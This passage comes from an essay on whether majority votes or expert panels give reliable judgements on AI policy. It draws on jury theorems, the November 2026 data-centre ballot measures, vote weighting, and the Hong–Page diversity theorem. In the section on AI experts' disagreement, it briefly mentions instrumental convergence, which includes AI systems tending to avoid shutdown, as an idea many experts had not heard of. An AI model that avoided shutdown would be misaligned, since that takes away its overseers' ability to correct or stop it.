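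Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2016) developed the same idea, in which each voter tries to answer her own question correctly, such as whether the data centre would be good for her. Democracy can then serve most people's interests even if nobody votes with the common good in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two difficulties. First, the standard counts how many people benefit and ignores how much is at stake for each. If 55 households in a hundred would each gain $100 a year in lower taxes and 45 would each suffer noise that they would pay $400 a year to avoid, approval suits the majority but leaves the hundred households $12,500 a year worse off. Second, the correct answer depends on who votes. A data centre may be bad for most people in its town and good for most people in the state, so the town and the state can reach opposite verdicts and both be right.

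People's interests may also conflict in some circumstances and coincide in others. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) models voters who don't know which circumstances they are in, and finds conditions under which even a very large majority may fail to reach the correct decision. For example, a town might vote on a data centre that would normally enrich half its residents but might drain the aquifer they all drink from. Residents who expect to gain have to weigh a likely private benefit against an uncertain shared danger, so their votes may reveal little of what they know about the danger.

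A majority can therefore be trustworthy about what suits most voters and have nothing to tell the official about whether AI is dangerous.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. The side that favoured limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The measures did widely different things.

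| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, often on large ones only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers that seek tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
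| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or other permission for data centres | 5 | Defeated |
| Terms for a village's negotiations with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | Defeated |

The last row shows the industry's only victory, in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), overstates the result, since only 17 of the 41 measures banned anything, and most of those left some data centres legal. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, which ordinary data centres can stay under but the giant ones built for AI can't. The New Republic also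 describes a Kansas measure that puts a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

Voters' reasons were mostly local. The National Law Review lists power, water, noise and land use, along with a wish for a direct say in large projects. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds how fast companies are building for AI. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes a Texas organiser on rural anger that officials are giving billions to data centres while saying there is no money for schools. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* reports that when Gallup asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons, half cited its use of resources such as water and energy, 22% quality of life and about a fifth higher costs. *Ai data centers gallup survey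 70 percent opposition* (2026), a news summary of the same poll, includes negative views of AI among the other common reasons.

Most of the money was apparently on the losing side, so an official need not worry much that industry spending decided the votes. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the projects, and the article gives no total for either side. Even if the true ratio was far smaller, the industry side still spent more.

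### What the votes are worth on questions A and C

Suppose a tenth of those voters decided on question A, voting for limits if they expected a catastrophe, and that they are right 60% of the time. Then 6% of the electorate votes for limits on that ground if a catastrophe is coming and 4% if not, a difference of two points. Limits won 77% of the vote, according to Mother Jones, so they would have passed comfortably in either case. To learn anything about catastrophe from the result, the official would have to know to within a point or so how the vote would have gone on water and bills alone.

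A voter who fears catastrophe also has little practical reason to vote for a local ban, since the company can build in the next county and train the same model there. Her vote is mainly expressive, even if her fear is sincere.

Surveys support keeping the two questions apart. In Gallup's poll of March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. If fear of disaster drove these answers, the nuclear plant would probably have drawn more opposition. Views of data centres have also changed without a matching change in views of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

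On question C, which residents are well placed to judge, the same votes are much better evidence. Suppose limits won 77% of the vote in a town where they were in the interest of only 45% of voters. Even if that 45% all voted for limits, the other 32 points would have to come from the 55% who stood to gain from data centres, so 58% of that group would have voted against their own interest. That would take a shared mistake, because if their mistakes were random and they judged their own interest better than chance, most of them would have voted the other way.

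Voters are most likely to share a mistake about electricity bills. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and Fox 2 Detroit quotes a political researcher there who found that worry about rising bills was as common in cities as in farming communities. But the price of power usually depends on demand across a whole region, so a town that bans data centres may pay almost as much as before if its neighbours allow them. Residents could be right that data centres raise bills but wrong that their own ban will lower them. They can also judge whether a site is too noisy better than they can choose a cap of 25 megawatts, which critics quoted by the National Law Review say has no clear technical basis.

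The official should not extend the result to towns that haven't voted. Citizens' petitions put more than half the measures on the ballot, so opponents had already organised in most of the places that voted, and four of the 41 contests took place in Wilmington, Ohio. A town with cheap water, empty industrial land and few jobs has its own correct answer to question C, and perhaps only its residents can supply it.

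## Fifth step: compare a large electorate with a small expert panel

An official who distrusts a public majority can ask a few specialists instead. Jury theorems cover both cases, since an expert panel that decides by majority is a small electorate with a high p. Which group is more likely to be right depends on each group's size, its members' competence and how often they err together.

### If everyone errs independently

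Eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, reach a correct majority 92% of the time. An electorate whose members are each right 51% of the time needs about 5,000 voters to match them. If voters are right 55% of the time, about 200 are enough, and if they are right 50.5% of the time, about 20,000 are needed. If they are right only 49% of the time, no number is enough, because adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

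National electorates are far larger than 5,000, so on this arithmetic the comparison depends on whether lay competence is above or below one half. The official would have to know p to within a percentage point, and the range she could defend in the second step was many times wider.

### If both groups share errors

Experts read the same papers and learn the same methods, so their errors are also correlated. Suppose their shared evidence points to the right answer on 85% of questions like the official's, and each expert is right on those questions with probability 0.78. On the other 15%, the evidence is misleading and each expert is right with probability 0.25. Average competence is still 0.70, but the panel of 11 is now right on 98% of the helpful questions and only 3% of the misleading ones, or 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.03 = 84% overall.

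| Experts on the panel | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.802 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.839 |
| 101 | above 0.9999 | 0.850 |

The lay electorate in the third step had an accuracy cap of 70%, because its shared evidence misled it on 30% of questions. The panel is 14 points more accurate, and no increase in turnout can close the gap. To match the panel, the electorate's cap would have to rise to about 84%, which means the evidence that reaches the public could mislead on no more than about 16% of questions, compared with 15% for the evidence that reaches experts.

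In an electorate of millions, when the evidence is helpful, the majority gets the question right whether individual voters are right 51% or 60% of the time. The comparison therefore depends on how often each group's evidence misleads it, and the public could beat the panel if it had better evidence, even with much weaker reasoning. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) cites such a case. American households, who know little macroeconomics but see prices every week, predicted the inflation surge of 2021–2022 while central bankers and other experts played it down. On AI, the closest parallel is residents' first-hand evidence on Question C, the ban on data centres.

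### Adding weaker members

The official might add members of the public to the panel, hoping to combine the strengths of both groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, less competent members lower the panel's average competence, but a larger group more easily outvotes individual mistakes, and either effect can be stronger.

The proof in the first section about two newcomers shows where the balance lies. Suppose each existing member is right with probability p and two newcomers are each right with probability r. The newcomers rescue more decisions than they spoil if

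r/(1 − r) > √(p/(1 − p)).

Whatever the panel's size, the newcomers' odds of being right must therefore exceed the square root of the existing members' odds. If each existing member is right 70% of the time, their odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the square root is 1.53, so two newcomers help only if each is right more than 60% of the time. That threshold rises to 67% if existing members are right 80% of the time, and to 75% if they are right 90% of the time.

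Adding two lay voters, each with a 0.51 chance of being right, to the 11 independent experts would lower the majority's accuracy from 92.2% to 90.5%. Accuracy keeps falling until there are about 220 lay voters, when the mixed group is right only 72% of the time. It then rises, but it takes about 4,600 lay voters to bring the group back to 92%. A consultation that combines a few hundred citizens with a dozen experts and counts every vote equally could thus do much worse than the experts alone. If each new voter is closer to chance than the one before, the majority's accuracy can even fall towards one half as the group grows, according to the encyclopedia.

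### Weighting the votes

The official can avoid this damage by giving better voters more weight. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that, if errors are independent, the most reliable rule gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) and picks the side with the greater total. This is equivalent to the first section's rule for turning votes into odds, because adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

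If one voter is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, their weights, using natural logarithms, are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker voters together outweigh the strongest, so the best rule is a simple majority, which is right 82.6% of the time. Once the strongest voter is right more than 84.5% of the time, her weight exceeds the other two combined, and the best rule is to follow her alone. At 90%, for example, her weight is 2.20, and following her is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a simple majority.

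With more voters, the weaker ones can improve the result without outvoting the stronger ones. Romaniega Sancho repeats an example in which two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best two gives 90% accuracy, and a simple majority of all five gives 87.7%. Under a weighted rule, the weaker three decide only when the best two disagree, and the group is right 92.7% of the time.

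On this scale, an expert at 0.70 carries as much weight as about 21 lay voters at 0.51. The official's poll split 520 to 481, a margin of 39 votes, which at p = 0.51 carries slightly less weight than two such experts. A panel of such experts that splits 7 to 4 the other way should outweigh the poll.

She can apply the same method to each group as a whole. Suppose the panel is right 84% of the time and the electorate 70%, and they disagree. The odds in the panel's favour are (0.84/0.16)/(0.70/0.30), or 2.25, so the panel has about a 69% chance of being right. If they agree, there is about a 92% chance that both are right. Both figures assume that the two groups err independently, which is generous because many voters take their opinions from experts.

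Weighting votes can reduce accuracy if the estimates behind the weights are wrong. If the voter estimated to be right 90% of the time is actually right 75% of the time, following her gives 75% accuracy, while a simple majority of the three would have given 80.5%.

### Fewer people with more time

Competence also depends on how long people study a question. The 2024 paper *More, better or different?*, by Gustaf Arrhenius and Klas Markström, compares giving a fixed budget of hours to one person with dividing it among several. In the basic model, everyone starts with a competence of 0.50 and gains in proportion to the time spent. If a month of study takes one person to 0.80, three people with ten days each reach only 0.60. Their majority is right 64.8% of the time, less often than the single person.

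A larger group can outperform a smaller one if working together makes its members learn faster. When time is short, each member of a group of three has to learn more than twice as fast as someone working alone. The figure is more than three times for a group of seven and more than four times for a group of 11. It grows with the square root of the group's size n, as √(πn/2), so members of a group of 1,001 would have to learn about 40 times as fast. Arrhenius and Markström suggest that slow learning may help explain why majorities in very large groups are far from infallible. Communication becomes harder as a group grows, so competence may stay close to one half, and correlated errors need not explain all of the majority's fallibility.

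They also compare one expert with a group of non-experts, all with the same time to learn. While competence is still near one half, the expert must learn about 2.7 times as fast to match the majority vote of 11 non-experts, and about 25 times as fast to match that of 1,001. So if each of the 1,001 non-experts has reached a competence of 0.51, the expert needs about 0.75, close to the exact figure of 0.737 for their majority vote.

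Groups regain the advantage if there is a limit to how accurate study can make anyone. If everyone stops improving at two thirds, one person with unlimited time is right 67% of the time, and a majority of three people with independent errors is right 74% of the time. Question A, the forecast of a catastrophe, plausibly has such a limit. But if people stop improving because they have all exhausted the same evidence, they share their remaining errors, and adding a second or third person helps little.

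### Small crowds in models and experiments

Some research finds that small groups beat large ones even when nobody in the small group is better than average. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled groups of animals that choose by majority between two options, such as two patches of food. Each animal relies either on a cue it samples independently or on one that the whole group perceives the same way. A very large group is sure to be right only if more than half its members have correct information of their own. Otherwise it follows the shared cue, even if only a minority of its members rely on that cue.

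Suppose people judge from their own experience three quarters of the time and are then right 60% of the time. Otherwise they follow a news story that everyone has seen, which is right half the time. One person is right 57.5% of the time. A majority vote is most accurate, at 65%, in a group of about 17. Its accuracy falls to 58% in a group of 101 and to about 50% in a group of thousands. If the story is wrong, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong too, but a small group may by chance contain enough people who judge correctly from their own experience.

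Kao and Couzin calculated how often very large groups become almost infallible. This happens for half of the possible combinations of cue reliabilities if animals always use the more reliable cue, and for 18% if they use each cue in proportion to its reliability. These shares treat every combination as equally likely, so they don't measure how common such conditions are in nature, let alone among voters.

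Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, reached a similar result for committees that face many decisions, some easy and some surprisingly difficult. Committee members are mostly right about the easy ones and mostly wrong about the difficult ones, and they can't tell in advance which are which. Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, gives estimates of individual accuracy from four fields.

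| Field | Right on easy tasks | Right on difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 88% | 34% |
| Medicine | 81% | 41% |
| Economics | 86% | 43% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 38% |

Suppose 80% of election forecasts are easy. One forecaster is right 77% of the time, a panel of five or seven 83%, and a very large panel 80%, because it gets every easy question right and every difficult one wrong. The panel of five still gets 22% of the difficult ones right. In the official's example, each expert was right only 25% of the time when the evidence was misleading. Even a panel of 11 had little chance of a correct majority in those cases, so larger panels lost little there and did slightly better overall.

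The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, summarises the finding as an advantage for groups of around five to seven. The gain over a very large group is modest, at three points in the election example. It comes from comparing large and small samples of the same experts, so it doesn't show that five experts do better than the public. Galesic warns against using the result to dismiss referendums and elections, where people often want different things.

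Other studies choose the small crowd by skill. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) ranked judges by past accuracy and averaged the estimates of the best few. They used 40 laboratory data sets, with about 31,700 estimates from nearly 1,400 people, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators by professional economists from 1969 to 2009. The average of the best three to six judges consistently beat the judge with the best record, and matched or beat the average of everyone.

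Relying on the single best judge is a poor choice partly because past success is an unreliable guide to future accuracy. In early 2006 *The Wall Street Journal* named the economist Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of a panel of roughly 50 over the previous six months. Over the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Averaging the estimates of several good judges reduces this risk, and their errors partly cancel because some guess too high and others too low. Most people overlook this cancellation. When Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters with typical errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, 67 of 96 adults thought that averaging the five forecasts would give an error of 30, which would be true only if none of the errors cancelled.

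Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested selection on a much larger scale with fantasy soccer, a game in which millions of people pick real footballers and score points based on how well those footballers play. They found that they could identify in advance a smaller crowd that beat the whole crowd. But Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who Should Be the Captain This Week?*, found that in the same game, crowds chosen for the diversity of their members' social media activity beat crowds of the top 10% or 20% on past performance. Skill is evidently not the only useful basis for selection, and the sixth step covers the case for diversity.

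Economists find out within months whether they were right, and fantasy managers find out within a week. The researchers who select them find out just as quickly. People who forecast an AI catastrophe don't get such quick feedback. The economic and laboratory studies also averaged numbers, which preserves information that a yes-or-no vote discards.

### How high a p do AI experts deserve?

The figure of 0.70 was an assumption, and disagreement among experts limits how high it can be. If experts split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, at least 40% of them are wrong whichever answer is correct, so their average competence on that question is at most 0.60. An average of 0.70 across many questions is possible only if the larger side averages at least 70% of the experts.

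AI experts are far more divided than that about catastrophe. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If "is the chance at least 10%?" has a correct answer on today's evidence, the researchers' average competence on it was at most 0.62, and at most 0.51 on the most evenly divided wording.

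The verdict of a panel drawn from such a population depends partly on chance. If experts divide 55 to 45, a random panel of 11 sides with the larger camp about 63% of the time, and two such panels reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time. The official learns more from a survey of the whole field than from a panel of 11.

She also needs to know why the experts differ. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Someone who is excellent at building AI systems may therefore not know one of the main arguments about their long-term dangers, and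 on question A may be closer to a well-informed lay voter than to a specialist. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain the disagreement, because AI experts and superforecasters still differed widely after trying to persuade one another in the 2022 tournament described in the second step.

Agreement does not prove competence either, as the experts' forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad in the second step showed. People who trained in the same departments, publish at the same conferences and test the same few systems tend to be surprised by the same things.

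Money is also a common cause. Many of the people who best understand the most capable systems work for the companies that build them, and some own shares in them. Researchers at organisations that exist to reduce AI risk have an opposite stake, since their funding depends on people taking the risk seriously. The official should consider both stakes when interpreting a verdict, though neither shows that anyone is wrong.

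Suppose four of the 11 panel members will say that no catastrophe is coming whatever they believe, and the other seven vote sincerely and are independently right 70% of the time. If a catastrophe is coming, the panel says so only 33% of the time, because at least six of the seven sincere members have to vote yes. If none is coming, the panel votes yes less than 0.4% of the time. A yes verdict multiplies the odds that a catastrophe is coming by nearly 90, but a no verdict multiplies the odds that none is coming by only about 1.5. If all 11 members voted sincerely with the same accuracy, either verdict would multiply the odds in its favor by about 12. The official should ask panel members to declare their interests, and give extra weight to a verdict that goes against those interests.

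### Picking the members

A panel's advantage depends on picking its members correctly. David Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so people excluded from a decision could fairly refuse to be ruled by those chosen. He objects to giving experts power, whereas the official may only want their opinion, but her doubts about who is competent also make that opinion weaker evidence.

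Suppose half the people who look like experts are right 70% of the time and the other half only 50%, and she can't tell them apart. If errors are independent, a panel of 11 picked at random from them is right 75% of the time, compared with 92% for a panel of 11 real experts. About 1,200 lay voters who are each right 51% of the time would match the randomly picked panel, instead of the 5,000 needed to match the real experts.

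Such mistakes are likely because people judging expertise are swayed by how confident someone sounds, how much they talk and how much information they have, according to research that Mannes and colleagues review. The same research suggests that people can often pick out the better members of a group but can't reliably pick the best one. This favours a panel of several good candidates over a search for one outstanding adviser.

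A record of past forecasts is a better guide, but it has to be long. To tell a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, with no more than a 5% chance of error either way, the official would need about 240 unrelated questions whose answers are now known. With 40 questions, the better forecaster would score higher about four times in five. That may be good enough for choosing a panel to make the forecasts within question B, on slowing frontier AI, such as how long regulators will take to approve an application. Nobody has a record of forecasting catastrophes caused by AI, so for question A she would have to assume that people who forecast next year's AI systems well can also forecast disasters a decade away.

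## Sixth step: test whether the argument from diversity applies

A panel of experts loses much of its advantage when its members think alike. Some theorists cite the diversity-trumps-ability theorem as proof that a varied public can beat any panel, however able its members. An official should check whether a public vote on AI meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem concerns differences in how people search for a solution, not the independence of votes covered in the third step. Two people can search in different ways and still make the same mistake because they read the same story.

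### How people search in the model

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) begins with a set of possible solutions and a function V that gives each solution a value. The solutions might be engine designs, with V measuring their efficiency. Each person has a perspective, which is a way of representing the solutions, and a heuristic, which is a rule for deciding what to try next. Two engineers may picture the same engine differently, or picture it the same way but try changing different parts.

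A person starts from some solution, uses her heuristic to look for a better one, moves whenever she finds one, and stops when she can't. Her stopping point is a local optimum, though a better solution may exist. Her ability is the average value of her stopping points over all possible starting points. Members of a group work on the same solution, and when one gets stuck another takes over, so the group stops only at a solution that none of its members can improve.

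*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023, last revised January 2025) gives a small example that fits AI policy well. Romaniega is the Romaniega Sancho whose doubts about Condorcet's theorem came up in the second step. Suppose Carla, Dan and Eve want to improve a law on licensing frontier AI, and there are four possible drafts, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The table shows where each person stops.

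| Starting point | Carla | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 (25 points) | Draft 2 | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
| Draft 2 (50 points) | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 2 |
| Draft 3 (75 points) | Draft 4 | Draft 3 | Draft 3 |
| Draft 4 (100 points) | Draft 4 | Draft 4 | Draft 4 |
| Average value | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Carla is the most able, but she gets stuck at draft 2, and a second person who searches exactly as she does would get stuck there too. Carla and Dan together always reach draft 4. From draft 1, Carla moves to draft 2, Dan moves to draft 3 and Carla moves to draft 4. Even Dan and Eve, who are both less able than Carla, average 81.25 points as a pair, which is more than she averages alone, although she is more likely than they are to find draft 4.

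### The theorem and its proof

Hong and Page prove their result under these conditions:

- Everyone uses the same measure of value, and exactly one solution is the best.
- Everyone is able, in the sense that nobody ever exchanges a solution for a worse one.
- The problem is difficult, so nobody reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, somebody in the pool can find an improvement.
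- One type of person has the highest ability, with no ties.
- The pool and the groups are large enough, and the same type of person can turn up in a draw any number of times.

Now suppose we draw many people at random from the pool and keep the most able as one group. We then draw a second group of the same size at random from the pool. By the theorem, with probability one, there are sizes of the first draw and of the groups at which the random group does better.

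The proof has two parts. As the random group grows, it becomes almost certain to include, for every point short of the best solution, someone who can improve on it, and such a group always reaches the best solution. As the pool from which the top group is chosen grows, copies of the single best type fill that group. Copies get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than one member alone, who by assumption sometimes fails to find the best solution.

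The mathematician Abigail Thompson's 2014 paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six types of problem-solver. Fifty rolls have a better than 99.9% chance of showing every face, so a random group of 50 almost certainly contains all six types. In a pool of 10,000 rolls, the best type almost certainly comes up more than 50 times, which means the 50 best problem-solvers are all of that type. The theorem therefore compares a group that contains every type with a group that contains only one.

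### The ring simulation

Hong and Page also used a computer simulation to compare groups of different people, without relying on copies. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver has three different jumps of 1 to 12 places, used in a fixed order, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with jumps of 1, 4 and 11 looks one place ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever she finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three jumps leads to one.

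In one run the best solver averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3, a small difference. Working alone, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 and ten random solvers averaged 85.6. But when the members of each group took turns, the random group did better, scoring 94.7 against 93.2 for the ten best. The table shows average scores over 50 runs.

| Group size | Longest jump | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
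| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best solvers lose because they tend to have the same few jumps. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) repeated the simulation in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and found that nearly half the random groups of ten had all 12 possible jumps among their members. By my calculation from the same settings, about 87% of random groups of ten have at least 11.

 
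Such a group searches almost everything within reach, which a narrower group of abler members can hardly match.

### Objections to the mathematics

Thompson found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page published it. Their formal condition required only that, for every solution except the best, some solver would move to a different one, not necessarily a better one. In her counterexample, four solutions have values of 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver gets stuck at both solutions worth 2, a second moves from one of them to the other, and a third moves back. Some solver can move from each of these two solutions, but a group that reaches either never gets to the best one. The theorem becomes true if no two solutions have the same value, or if, for every solution except the best, some solver can find a strictly better one.

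The error was real, but it is easy to repair. Scott Page replied in 2015 that his book *The Difference* (2007) already required that somebody be able to improve on any solution except the best. Romaniega objects that the book requires only that no solution except the best be a local optimum for everyone. But the 2004 paper defines a local optimum as a solution from which a person can find nothing better, so Page's wording is sufficient. Daniel Kuehn (2017) proposed a tie-breaking rule instead. Romaniega answers, correctly, that choosing between two middling solutions doesn't lead anyone to the best one. But if the rule ranks one of them above the other for everybody, one of Thompson's three solvers moves to a worse solution, and her example no longer meets the conditions.

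Romaniega's own counterexample concerns ties between solvers. In it, four solutions are worth 20, 30, 50 and 100. One solver gets stuck at the first two and moves from the third to the fourth, so she averages 62.5. Another moves from either of the first two to the third, gets stuck there, and also averages 62.5. Together they always reach the best solution, so no random group can beat a top group that includes both. Hong and Page assume a unique best solver, so the example doesn't contradict their theorem. It does refute their remark that this assumption holds automatically if no two solutions are equally good and every starting point is equally likely.

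Thompson and Romaniega also call the repaired theorem trivial, because its conditions nearly state its conclusion. If everyone together can always find the best solution and the most able person can't, then everyone together does better than the most able person. This isn't an error, since every valid proof draws out what its assumptions contain, but the theorem gives the official little reason to believe its conclusion beyond her reasons for believing the conditions. Romaniega contrasts it with Condorcet's theorem, where it takes calculation to find how fast a majority's reliability grows with the size of the group.

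### Objections to how people use it

Page wrote that the theorem is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true", and he used it to give advice on hiring. Hong and Page ask whether an organisation should hire the 20 applicants with the highest test scores or 20 at random. The theorem doesn't answer this, because its top group consists of copies of one person. Thompson points out that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would share out the walls. If copies of the most able person could divide the work, they might find the best solution themselves. The objection doesn't apply to the simulation, because its ten best solvers are all different.

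The simulation, however, is not an example of the theorem, so it has to be judged as separate evidence. As Thompson notes, a solver at the second-highest point on the ring can improve only if the highest point is within reach. With jumps of up to 12 places, that happens in about 0.6% of landscapes. In the rest, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point, which violates the theorem's condition that some solver can always improve.

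Thompson also argued that the random groups won because they were random, not because they were diverse. She built groups of ten that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But that measure compares jumps position by position, so it treats a solver with jumps 5, 6, 9 and a solver with jumps 9, 5, 6 as completely different, even though they have the same three jumps. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different jumps as possible, and these clearly beat random groups. Daniel Singer also argued against Thompson's explanation in a separate paper that year. On this point, Hong and Page's defenders have the better argument.

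Grim and colleagues nevertheless think that people have drawn far too much from the simulation. They repeated it with groups of nine on 1,000 landscapes, and the random group beat the nine best solvers 97.6% of the time. But the values on Hong and Page's ring are random, so success on one landscape is no guide to success on another. On one landscape, all nine of the best solvers had jumps of 4 and 12. On the next two, none of the nine best had either. Expertise should carry over to similar problems, as an expert on the fuel economy of this year's cars should also do well on next year's, so the best solvers were lucky rather than expert.

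The team then made the landscapes smoother by setting random values only at some points and joining them with straight lines. Once these points were on average more than about four places apart, the best solvers narrowly beat the random ones. At an average spacing of six places, the best solvers scored 0.760 and the random ones 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. Solvers that did well on one landscape also began to do well on others. Nearly all the top solvers now had a jump of 1, which helps in climbing a slope, and many had a jump of 12, which can clear a valley.

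The random group still wins on smooth landscapes if the longest available jump is at least about three times the average gap. It also does better if all members propose solutions at once and the group continues from the best one, instead of members taking turns. Smaller groups favour the best solvers, and groups that mix the best solvers with random ones often do better than either kind alone. Reijula and Kuorikoski found a similar pattern when they added a staircase of rising values that solvers with the right jumps could climb. The best solvers won when groups were small and the staircase was simple, and random groups had a slight advantage when groups were large and the staircase was complex.

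Questions about AI probably lie between the two extremes. Someone who understands how earlier systems improved has some advantage in forecasting the next ones, but nobody has shown that this advantage extends to forecasting a catastrophe.

### Landemore's step to democracy

Landemore bases her case for democracy on Hong and Page's result. In passages that Romaniega quotes, she models democracy as discussion that includes everyone on equal terms, followed by majority rule. She argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can know whose way of thinking it will need. The easiest way to get enough cognitive diversity is therefore to include everyone. She calls this addition to the theorem "Numbers Trump Ability", and it leads her to favour replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

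The simulation supports her point about uncertainty for problems that have nothing in common. On random landscapes, a group that did best on the last problem has no special ability on the next, and it is likely to have less variety than a random group. If new political problems resemble old ones, though, past performance is informative and the argument weakens.

Larger groups are more diverse, but the gains shrink quickly. In the ring simulation, one solver has 3 of the 12 jumps, ten random solvers have 11.3 between them on average, and twenty have nearly all of them, so the rest of a nation would add almost nothing. Including everyone matters more if the useful idea is rare. If one person in 100,000 has it, a random assembly of 500 has about a 0.5% chance of including such a person, while an electorate of 150 million contains about 1,500 of them. But those 1,500 can help only if others hear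 the idea and recognise its worth, because they cast only one vote in 100,000.

Landemore argues that one more uninformed participant will at most delay a discussion, not spoil it. In Hong and Page's model that is true by assumption, because nobody ever exchanges a solution for a worse one. Romaniega shows how much their result depends on this assumption by proving a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In his version, one group has limited variety but never makes a solution worse. The other has as much variety as possible, but one member makes one solution worse, and discussion ends if one member reverses another's change. The first group always reaches the best solution, while the second sometimes doesn't. Romaniega considers his assumptions more realistic than Hong and Page's, because members can disagree and the proof doesn't require copies of anyone, but he does not offer the theorem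 as a conclusion about society. The theorem still shows that an argument for including everyone needs evidence that discussion filters out bad ideas, which the seventh step examines.

### The conditions applied to questions A and B

The table compares the main conditions with a public vote on question A (the forecast of a catastrophe) and question B (whether to slow frontier AI).

| Condition | Question A | Question B |
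|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one measure of value | Yes, a correct forecast | No, as Ana and Ben show |
| Nobody exchanges a solution for a worse one | Doubtful, since nobody can check the answer in time | Plausible for some details of a policy |
| Nobody always finds the best solution | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody can always find an improvement | Not with only two answers | Plausible for drafts of a law |
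| Members work on one solution together | Not in a vote | Not in a vote |

The theorem cannot apply to any question with only two possible answers. Suppose the answers are yes and no, and yes is correct. The theorem assumes that nobody exchanges a solution for a worse one, so anyone who starts at yes stays there. It also assumes that the problem is difficult, meaning that each person fails from some starting point. That starting point can only be no, so everyone who starts at no stays there. But the theorem requires somebody who can improve on no, and no group can meet both this condition and the difficulty condition. Question A is a yes-or-no question, and so is question B as pollsters usually put it.

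Even with more answers on offer, voters would need to recognise an improvement. A person who meets a new argument about AI catastrophe can't test it against the outcome, and may mistake a bad argument for a good one. In the persuasion experiments described in the third step, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. On Question B, voters also have different goals. Suppose Carla changes a draft law to permit a longer delay in exchange for a lower risk. Ana will call the new draft better and Ben will call it worse, so the group has no shared standard for improvement.

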